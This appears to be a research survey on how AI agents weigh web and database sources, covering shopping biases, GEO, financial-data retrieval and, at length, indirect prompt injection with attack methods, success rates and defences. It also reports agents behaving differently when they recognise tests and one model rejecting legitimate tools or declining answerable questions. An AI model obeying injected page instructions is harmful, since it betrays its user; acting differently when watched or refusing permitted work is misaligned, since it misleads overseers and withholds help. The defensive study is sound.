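Claude resisted every attack, but it also rejected legitimate tools. When the stakes were lower because four of the tasks only required reading information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, it stopped rejecting OpenClaw as illegitimate but still gave no useful answer in three of them. In smaller checks on another skill system and on ordinary developer tools, it rejected nothing legitimate, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

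### Position and labels in shopping

A research agent can include a claim from the tenth search result along with everything else it found, but a shopping agent usually has to choose one product. Position can matter much more in that case. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels, then estimated the effect of each feature with a standard model of choice:

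$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability that the agent buys product $j$, and $U_j$ is a score that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and other features. If all eight products are otherwise identical, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that a product has a 4.5% chance of being bought in the bottom right corner and about a 27% chance in the second place of the top row. All three models tested favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list and when the prompt told them to ignore position.

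Labels also changed what the agents bought. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time:

| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The shop controls these labels, but sellers write their own product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a few raised the share by more than 15 points.

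Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the influence of a seller's claims in money. They offered an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of choices the product wins when it costs a fraction $g$ more than the other, the value of the sentence is

$$g^*=\inf\{g: S(g)\le\tfrac12\}$$

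which is the smallest price increase that cancels the sentence's advantage. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product with either a neutral extra sentence or a claim of 10,000 customers, so the two looked equally powerful. The neutral sentence turned out to be worth 2.0% of the price and the customer claim 12.9%.

"Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so the model considered whether the experts were relevant, although it had no way to check whether they existed. The same phrase on headphones was worth only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, partly because that model responds more strongly to price.

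The two shopping studies give very different estimates of how much position is worth. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that paid close attention to price. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving from the bottom row to the top was worth roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The studies tested different models, but the number of products probably matters as well. An agent can easily compare two short descriptions, but it may not carefully compare all of them when there are eight products.

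In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), a test of agent memory, GPT-5 mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at more products and found a suitable one for $13.45. An agent that buys the first acceptable product gives the seller at the top of the list a large advantage, even if the agent has no preference for that position. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare products more thoroughly.

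### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping web pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in ordinary search results. Most of it is normal marketing, but fraudsters can use the same methods. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites pages automatically and uses a second model to predict how an AI search system will respond, so it needs fewer trials on the real one.

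A mention in the answer itself is valuable because few people click through to the sources. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources. Few readers would therefore notice a false source.

It is less clear how well GEO works. *SlopShape* (2026) cites an early finding that editing a page can raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Chen and Koudas point out that the founding study started from a fixed set of sources, so it did not test whether the system would have retrieved the page.

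Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers about US home internet services and business software from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They then repeated the questions through the companies' APIs to see what the systems searched for. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. It retrieved an average of 26 pages per question on home internet and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

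Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while the pages' features explained 2.8%. The results did not support some popular advice on generative engine optimization (GEO), such as adding a section of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a section received 18.1% more citations in a comparison across websites, but there was no clear difference between pages with and without one on the same website. AI systems cited the websites that used these sections more anyway.

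Pages received more citations when their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. Zou and colleagues used the same principle when they began each planted passage with the question itself.

If a fraudster's page about Northgate misled the agent, the furniture maker might not find the page by searching on Google. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Repeating the question may not bring up the page either, because ChatGPT writes new queries each time. Two runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages.

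A model's prior knowledge of a company also affects its choices. Chen and Koudas gave descriptions of internet providers and business software to ChatGPT's model, along with a statement that the names were random and carried no information. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

Search results mattered far more for small software companies, about which the model had little prior information. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named such a company, the odds that its answer also named the company were 39.7 times as high, compared with 4.2 times for the large internet providers. This association may not be causal, but it suggests that an agent's view of a little-known supplier such as Northgate would depend heavily on what others had published about it.

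## Tests of structured data against web search

An agent can sometimes query a structured source instead of relying on scraped web content, which is text that software extracts from pages written for human readers. A structured source is a database or programming interface that returns labelled values with defined fields, units and dates. Agents have usually done better with structured sources, although some of the largest gaps in performance have other causes.

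### What a structured source supplies

Many statistics need more description than a web page gives them. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists some of the series that could answer a simple request for inflation figures. For the US, these include a consumer price index, a chained version of that index, a price index for personal consumption and a price index for the whole economy.

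In another example from the slides, an AI tool gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's October 2024 figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The tool's figure matches neither, but it looks plausible because it lies between them.

A good structured source removes much of this ambiguity by identifying the measure, unit, period and version, so that a user can tell a first estimate from a later revision. It also has a named issuer responsible for correcting mistakes. Many databases don't do all of this. USAFacts' *AI-ready data* recommends that US government agencies publish update times and data dictionaries, which define each field.

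### One revenue figure by two routes

Suppose the furniture maker is considering a three-year contract with Halden Forest, an imaginary listed timber company, and asks the agent for Halden's revenue from July to September 2025. Halden's financial year begins in April, so the company calls this period the second quarter of its 2026 financial year.

The agent searches the web for Halden's second-quarter revenue and gets a snippet from a news story that gives £801 million, which is the total for the first six months. The company's results announcement has the right figure, £412 million, in a table with columns for three months and six months, this year and last. The unit appears once, above the table, and text extraction may separate it from the numbers. Halden has since sold a sawmill business and restated the quarter's revenue as £389 million, so a newer page correctly gives the restated figure.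 The agent has to work out each figure's measure, period, unit and version from the surrounding text.

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave agents a database that lets them answer this kind of question in three calls. The first call turns the company's name into an identifier. The second searches the measures available for that company, and the third returns the value of a chosen measure for a chosen period. The agent doesn't have to read a table or look for the unit.

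An agent still has to name the period correctly. Kim and Huang's database names a financial year after the calendar year in which it begins, so Halden's 2026 financial year would appear there as 2025. If the agent requested Halden's second quarter of 2026, it would get a real revenue figure for the wrong year.

### Results from FinRetrieval

Kim and Huang tested agents on 500 questions about public companies, such as Stryker's amortisation of intangible assets in 2020. Some agents could only search the web, while others could also query the database. Half the configurations used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at greater length before answering.

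| Configuration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 23.0% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Web only, with extended reasoning | 19.8% | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Web and database | 88.0% | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| Web and database, with extended reasoning | 90.8% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

With the database and extended reasoning, the three models were within two percentage points of one another, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

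Claude's 71-point gap, the most striking result, is a poor measure of how much a database helps. Kim and Huang say that Claude's web tool returned only snippets, while Google's and OpenAI's tools could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. But in an appendix they describe snippets as a limitation for all the models, so it is unclear how much the tools differed.

Claude also left 55% of questions unanswered, compared with 8% for OpenAI's model and under 1% for Google's. In one example, a snippet gave a company's third-quarter revenue as $45.2 billion, but Claude recommended checking the company's investor relations page instead of answering.

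*LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search on recent news, provides further evidence that the search tool affects accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 42% lower with Anthropic's search service than with the researchers' software, while GPT-5.2's was 16% higher with OpenAI's service.

Kim and Huang scored giving up the same as giving a wrong figure, which makes Claude look worse than it would to users who would rather get no answer than a wrong one. If the rates of giving up apply to the runs with extended reasoning, Claude gave a wrong figure on about 25% of questions, GPT-5.2 on about 21% and Gemini on about 30%. The furniture maker would lose some time if an agent gave up, but a wrong revenue figure could lead it to sign a bad three-year contract.

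The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are a better guide to the database's benefit. When both models used extended reasoning, the database cut their failure rates by about two-thirds, from 29.2% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.8% to 9.4% for Gemini.

Even this probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company that supplies the database, and they took both the questions and the answers from it, so every question had an answer there. They also left out about 9% of the entries, including those that software had tagged without human checking, because such entries contain more errors.

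A real user's questions would not all have answers in the database. Let $k$ be the share that do, $d$ the agent's accuracy on those questions and $w$ its accuracy when it has to rely on the web. Its overall accuracy is

$$kd+(1-k)w$$

If the database covers half the questions, Gemini's accuracy is about 80% and Claude's is about 55%. This assumes that the questions the database doesn't cover are no harder to answer from the web than the ones in the test, which is optimistic if databases mostly leave out obscure companies.

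The scoring also slightly favoured the database. Kim and Huang reviewed the failures of the agents that had the database and corrected 13 of those failures, but they don't report a similar review for the web-only agents. Thirteen corrections in 4,000 answers are too few to affect the comparison.

### Errors in querying a database

Kim and Huang traced the causes of all 46 errors made by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database and extended reasoning. In 29 cases it got the period wrong, and in nine it chose a similar but wrong measure, such as gross production instead of net production.

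Unusual financial years caused many of the period errors. Claude answered about 96% of questions correctly for companies whose financial year ends in December, but only 11 of 17 for companies whose year ends in March.

Another period error involved a revenue forecast by the software company Domo for the first quarter of its 2022 financial year. The question asked for the forecast Domo had made by March 2021, which was $56.5 million. The database stores each forecast under the period in which the company announced it, but agents requested the quarter the forecast was about and got $60 million, from a later announcement.

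Errors like these are hard to notice because the agent gets a genuine figure for the right company in the right unit, with no conflicting figure beside it. Repeating the query doesn't reveal the error, since it returns the same wrong figure.

Extended reasoning occasionally introduced errors. Some agents retrieved the right half-year figure and then adjusted it to fit the calendar year. Kim and Huang suggest explaining the database's naming rules in the description that the agent reads, which could prevent most of the best agent's errors. They did not test this, but it would take little effort to try.

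### Official statistics and the IMF's remedy

IMF staff found much lower accuracy when they asked ChatGPT for published statistics. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, requested a table of growth rates for the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt 25 times, with these results, as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist:

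| How the team entered the prompt | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The team probably scored the growth rates individually. Each table needed 56 of them, for seven countries over eight years. The scores of 34% and 17% can't be shares of whole tables, because any share of ten tables is a multiple of 10%.

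Loading the publication did not help, which suggests that having the right document does not replace the ability to query the data. But the evidence is thin. The five attempts were not independent because they took place in one conversation, where a model can repeat figures from its own earlier tables. The trial also did not test agents with database access, so it shows a weakness of chatbots but does not measure how much a database would help.

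The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small British test that illustrates the problem of versions. Two data scientists asked a range of AI tools for the UK's quarterly growth rates in 1973, and most of the tools answered wrongly or declined to answer. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter, although the page with the official figure, 4.9%, ranked first in the search results.

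The data scientists also found two pages from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) with different figures for 1973, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters. ChatGPT's answer differed from the current figures by 0.1 percentage points in those two quarters and matched them in the other two. ChatGPT may have accurately copied outdated official figures.

The IMF's remedy is to have the language model turn the user's question into a database query for a particular country, measure and period, instead of answering directly. The statistical agency's own interface then returns the number. According to the IMF's summary of Tebrake and colleagues' paper, this gives the exact published figure "every time".

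This should prevent the model from inventing or miscopying a number, but the model can still request the wrong one, as Kim and Huang's agents did. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the paper, warns that a system may use whichever index is most readily available as its measure of inflation if the data are poorly described. The user would get an official figure that answers a different question.

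### Which sources agents choose

Access to a database helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 178 questions about cryptocurrency markets. The test, CAIA, gave the models 23 tools, including web search and specialised services that report transaction records. GPT-5 did best, with 67.4% correct. Junior analysts averaged 80%, but on only a tenth of the questions.

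Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of the models' 23,463 tool calls, and specialised blockchain tools 35.6%. Dai and colleagues call this a "tool selection catastrophe", which seems too strong because only 43% of the questions were mainly about transaction records. More than a quarter were about finding and evaluating projects, where it is sensible to search the web for documentation. An agent may also need several web searches to find what one database call would return, so these shares may overstate any preference for the web.

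The individual failures are more convincing. One question was how many tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a site for creating cryptocurrencies. All 17 models had documentation for a data service that would have answered it in a single call, but they searched the web instead and got the answer wrong. Dai and colleagues blame deliberate misinformation for many such errors, but counts of tool calls can't show how often a false page was the cause.

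Government websites fall somewhere between databases and ordinary web pages, because they have an accountable issuer but usually present information in prose. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, used Claude to write 4,097 multiple-choice questions on matters such as fees, deadlines and eligibility, based on 576 official pages in Canada, the US and Australia. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% correctly. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77.3% and five people averaged 92.7%.

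On average, 63% to 71% of the web addresses each model cited were official. Models that cited a larger share of official pages were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5.4 mini had one of the highest official shares but ranked seventh for accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the group with lower shares.

To find the cause of the errors, Liu and colleagues gave each model the official page for every question it had failed and asked again. The models still failed fewer than 5% of these questions. The researchers then examined the original searches. Averaged across the models, 34.5% of failures came from not searching, and 37.6% came from searching without retrieving the right page. In about another quarter, the model had retrieved the right page but still answered incorrectly.

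The second figure may be too high, because a search counted as a failure unless it retrieved the exact page the question was based on. Another official page may have contained the same information.

Models differ widely in how often they search. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of Liu and colleagues' questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on another set of 1,000 prompts, GPT searched on 14% and Claude on 83%. A better database or official website doesn't help an agent that answers from memory.

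### Data behind filters

Many public databases have no interface that an agent can easily query, and their websites show the relevant records only after a user sets the right filters. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built around such sites, including ones for environmental monitoring, official statistics and software vulnerabilities. The best system scored 66.2% on a measure that combines the share of its listed items that were correct with the share of all correct items that it listed.

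Li and colleagues examined 156 failed attempts and found that agents had often reached a relevant website but chosen the wrong settings there. In 37.2% of the failures, the agent drifted to the wrong scope, and in 27.6% it applied the wrong criteria. Errors in putting the final answer together accounted for only 10.3%. An agent checking timber imports could make the same kind of mistake by leaving a filter set to last year or to a single port, and the resulting table would look normal.

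Some questions also require a calculation over many records. In *DRAMA* (2025), a web agent could open a page that listed minimum wages by US state, but it failed to answer how many states had a minimum above the federal one. If the same data is in a table, a short query can count the matching rows.

### Metadata and linked data

A publisher can add metadata (information that describes the data) to an ordinary web page instead of building an interface. Schema.org is a common vocabulary for such metadata. Software can use its labels to recognize that a number is a price or that a page contains a dataset.

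*Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 58 requests for data, such as air quality in Baltimore. One searched the open web, and the other searched 90 million records of datasets labelled with Schema.org. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could return up to three results per request.

The agent that used labelled datasets had 65.7% higher precision, meaning more of its results were relevant and usable. The open-web agent often returned articles about the data (20.1% of results) or general portals (8.5%) instead of the data. But it found something for 40% more of the requests, since many useful datasets have no labels.

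The researchers, who work at Google, built the labelled index, and another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. Their precision metric measures whether the agent found usable data, not whether the values are accurate. Labels can also be wrong. When building the index, the team used software to filter out roughly 80% of the pages with dataset labels because the labels were invalid or misused, so an agent that trusted every label would lose much of the benefit.

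Labels made less difference in Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*. They tested three versions of the pages of four organisations: plain, labelled, and redesigned with summaries, links to related items and instructions for AI agents. An AI judge scored the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5:

| Version of the page | One retrieval | Agent that could follow links |
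|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| With labels | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Redesigned | 4.69 | 4.70 |

Adding labels to a plain page made almost no difference for the agent. The redesign helped more, but the test was biased in its favour, as Volpini and colleagues acknowledge. They took the correct answers from the same data they used to write the redesigned pages, so an answer could score well by repeating the page's wording. They also work for WordLift, whose data platform the experiment used. The paper reports that labels raised scores by 0.17 points with a single retrieval, but the average scores differ by 0.27, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

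### Incomplete and mistaken databases

Values in a structured format are easier to retrieve, but they can still be wrong. Kim and Huang attributed 22 of the 524 failures they reviewed to errors in the database itself, such as mislabelled measures and mistranslated names. This is a small share, but they had already removed the least reliable entries. They also used the database's values as the correct answers, so a wrong value would have counted as right.

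Databases can also be incomplete or late. Until a supplier notices a new filing, extracts the figures and publishes them, the company's own website may be more up to date. According to *DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gaps in commercial databases of company events may be concentrated in small markets and local-language announcements. Financial institutions therefore need an independent way to find missing, outdated and misclassified records.

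An accountable issuer doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The two ONS pages came from the same authority, and at least one was out of date. A website can republish an official table without the issuer or the date, and a forged page can imitate an official source. Even a signed record of where a figure came from can't prove that the figure is correct.

### Checking a database against the web

Yao, Li and colleagues tested whether agents could use the web to check a database. They asked five models whether the delisting of a company's shares had been formally announced by the end of 2020, and if so, when and why. Delisting means removing a security from a stock exchange. The test has 1,200 cases: 400 with an announcement before the cut-off, 400 with one only afterwards, and 400 in which the shares were still listed.

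With web search, the models correctly judged whether there had been an announcement in 92.0% to 97.3% of cases. They were much worse at dating the announcements. In the 400 cases with an announcement before the cut-off, they gave the exact date only 36.5% to 46.0% of the time, and a date within a week 46.5% to 58.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, missed few announcements, so it gave the wrong date for about half of those it found.

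A delisting has several dates that are easy to confuse. The exchange may send a warning, announce a decision, suspend trading and remove the shares on four different days. Yao, Li and colleagues wanted the date when a formal decision was first disclosed publicly. A page that gives the last day of trading is accurate, but using its date would make the record wrong.

The agents were therefore much better at finding missing events than at completing the records. The same was true when the researchers used a statistical model to decide which answers to accept without human review. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the statistical model accepted 72.7% of test cases, with an error rate of 3.7%, but most of these had no announcement before the cut-off. Across the five AI models, it accepted few of the cases that did have an announcement, and 44% to 71% of those accepted contained an error.

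Agreement between a database and the web can still be strong evidence that an answer is right if the two make errors for different reasons. Suppose the database gives the right revenue figure 90% of the time and web search does so 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong figures match 5% of the time. The two sources will then agree on about 63% of questions, and 99.8% of the agreed figures will be right.

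But the same agent interprets the question for both routes. If it misunderstands the period in 5% of cases and gets the same wrong figure from both routes each time, only 93% of the agreed figures will be right, assuming each route's overall accuracy stays the same. An agent that thinks Halden's 2026 financial year began in April 2026 could find the wrong quarter in the database and then confirm it on Halden's own website. Asking for the period's start and end dates along with the figure would catch this mistake.

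## Experiments with instructions hidden in web pages

Unlike a misleading document, an indirect prompt injection changes the agent's task. For example, a page about Northgate Timber might tell the agent to email the furniture maker's customer list to a stranger. In SearchGEO, hidden commands worked far less often than false evidence, but their wording was fixed. Attackers who revise their commands after each failure have succeeded much more often.

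### How a page carries an instruction

A web page is a file of code that tells a browser what to display. The code can include text in the same colour as the background, text outside the visible area, descriptions of images, and comments meant only for programmers. A person looking at the page sees none of this. Software that extracts text for an agent often works from the code instead of the displayed page, so it may pass on the hidden text. An attacker doesn't always need to hide instructions, because few people watch what their agent reads. An ordinary comment far down a forum thread may also go unnoticed.

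In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They found that Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, acted on instructions that were invisible to the person viewing the page. When a model retrieves text from elsewhere, an attacker can leave instructions where the model is likely to find them, without typing into the conversation as researchers had mostly assumed was necessary. They also described staged attacks, in which a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from another site. They showed that such attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they worked.

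Whether an instruction reaches the model depends on the form in which the agent receives the page. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four forms: the page's code, a simplified text version, a screenshot, and the accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use). Converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an instruction, so a page that is harmless to one agent may be dangerous to another.

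Once the text is in the context, the model may obey it because developers train models to follow instructions and because, as Ye and colleagues found, the style of a passage can affect the model more than the label that marks its source. Attackers also often present their instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, so an agent trying to be helpful has a reason to comply.

### Starting and completing an attack

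In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers manage software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. They gave each agent a simple task, such as commenting on a post, and placed an attacker's instruction on a page the agent had to visit. The attacker could write posts and comments like any other user but couldn't change the page's layout. The 21 attacker goals ranged from posting an insult to deleting a project or changing the email address on an account. With two user tasks for each goal and two ways of delivering the instruction, each agent faced 84 cases.

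The researchers measured two attack success rates: how often the agent started to follow the instruction, and how often it completed the attacker's goal. GPT-4o judged the first from the record of the run, and a program checked the second by inspecting the site afterwards.

| Agent | Started to follow the attacker | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
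| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, warned not to obey web pages | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

The completion rate is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{completion rate}=s\times f$$

where $s$ is the share of cases in which the agent starts to follow the attacker and $f$ is the share of those that it finishes. GPT-4o started in 27 cases and finished one. The more capable o1 started in 72 and finished 14. Many hijacked agents clicked on the wrong things or drifted back to the user's task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". If o1 had finished nine-tenths of the attacks it started, its completion rate would have been 77%. Agents have become much better at multi-step tasks since 2025, so a low completion rate from that time is little reassurance unless the newer agents also start fewer attacks.

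Attackers succeeded more often when they knew what the user had asked for. They diverted a warned Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 50% of cases with that knowledge and 32% without it. For a warned GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 7%. A fraudster who publishes a page about Northgate's bank details can easily guess the task, because few agents would visit that page except to look up those details.

Later researchers have criticised WASP's attacks as too easy to resist. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that WASP's user tasks take only one or two steps, while some attacker goals take many, so an agent may appear to resist an attack only because carrying it out takes too many steps. An agent can also post the requested comment without reading the text that contains the attack, so *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) changes the task to make the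 right comment depend on that text.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *WARP* examined 4,608 runs by six leading models on four sets of injection tests, including WASP. When asked what the runs were for, the models identified more than half of the runs in each set as evaluations. On one set, adding an explicit sign that the run was an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. Agents may therefore be more vulnerable on real websites than these tests suggest, although the experiment doesn't show by how much.

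### Attackers who revise their instructions

WASP's attackers used fixed, hand-written instructions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead started with instructions taken mostly from live websites and had an automated attacker revise them. After each failure, the attacker received feedback on which parts of its goal the agent had not carried out. One model reviewed the run to work out why the attack had failed, and another rewrote the instruction. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and the researchers counted a success only when the agent carried out the attacker's whole goal.

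| Model | Original instruction | Within 64 attempts | Goals that change the answer | Goals that change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
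| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns also allow up to 64 attempts. Results with fixed instructions poorly predicted results with revised ones. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original instructions but was the most vulnerable once the instructions were revised. A buyer who compared agents by replaying known attacks could easily choose the more vulnerable one.

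For an agent that makes payments, the last column matters more than the overall rate. Judging from the figures, about 70% of the tasks had a goal that changed only the agent's answer, and these goals were easier to achieve. The gap between models is also much wider in the last column.

This attacker had some advantages that a real one might lack. It received detailed feedback, and the researchers reset the agent to the same state before every attempt. A fraudster can't see how the furniture maker's agent responded to a page. But many agents run on models that anyone can use, so the fraudster could test pages on a similar agent, then publish only the version that worked. *MUZZLE*, another system that learns from failed runs, found 44 new attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another.

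### Developers' own results

Developers report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from two tests. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, which covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

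The number of attempts explains only part of the difference between the tests. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks may have been harder to resist. OpenAI also uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and its own test, so the model may resist those attacks better than attacks from elsewhere.

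In practice, repeated attempts to attack an agent aren't independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten, but it was only 78.6% after 200, probably because some attacks worked readily and others hardly ever did. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so how vulnerable a model is can depend on the setting.

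The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and they are only a sample of what attackers might try.

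According to its account of its browser defences, Anthropic has also used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines known techniques. In such a test, attacks on an earlier version of its browser agent succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk.

These rates aren't a ranking of companies, because Opus 5's 0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92.9% come from different tests, with different goals, safeguards and attackers. Even the two Gray Swan results may not cover the same attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the rates also don't measure the chance that an attack will harm a particular user. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests.

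### Training models to ignore instructions in pages

Much of the improvement probably comes from training. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections, then trained its Gemini models to ignore them and carry out the user's request. The company reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. In one email test, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against the newly trained Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

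So training seems to have few downsides for users, but it doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI had trained o1 to give text from tools less authority than a user's request, yet o1 started to follow the attacker's instructions more often than any other model in WASP. Training can therefore leave a model very vulnerable, and an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The comparison doesn't show that the training made o1 worse, because the models ran in different software.

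### Screening pages before the agent reads them

A second model can screen each page and hold back those that appear to contain an attack. This is difficult because ordinary pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "click here to continue". Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested such detectors on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injected instruction. When the detectors read the pages' code, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of the attacks but wrongly flagged only 4.0% of the harmless pages.

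The researchers also trained a small detector only to spot these attacks. It missed about 2% of them and flagged 1.4% of the harmless pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for leading general models. But the detector's training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

Even low false-alarm rates add up over a long task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and false alarms occur independently, GPT-6 Astra would flag at least one page 95% of the time, and the small detector would do so 24% of the time. If each alarm stops the task, the furniture maker will soon want to switch the detector off. If the agent skips flagged pages instead, it may miss the only page with the correct account number. False alarms could be less common on ordinary websites, because the harmless pages in this test were copies of attacked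 ones.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a detector running alongside the agent caught nearly all attacks in unfamiliar tests, raised few false alarms and added no delay. However, *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that detectors largely miss attacks that contain no explicit instruction, and the fraudster's notice about Northgate's "updated payment details" contains none.

Models can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, when a model followed an injected instruction during a task, it also correctly flagged the page in a separate test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did both on about 20% of pages. This is much higher than the 2.1% in the table above, probably because the 20% counts any sign of following the instruction, while the 2.1% counts only cases where the attacker's whole goal was achieved. It may therefore be worth having a model check a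 page in a separate step before it starts thinking about the task, even if the same model does both.

### Designs that keep page text from choosing actions

Training and screening both depend on a model judging text correctly. A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes fail and limit what a page can influence. An ordinary agent chooses each action from everything in its context, including the user's request $u$ and the retrieved data $d$:

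$$\text{action}=f(u,d)$$

The alternative is to let the request alone determine which tools the agent will use, and to let the data supply only values for them:

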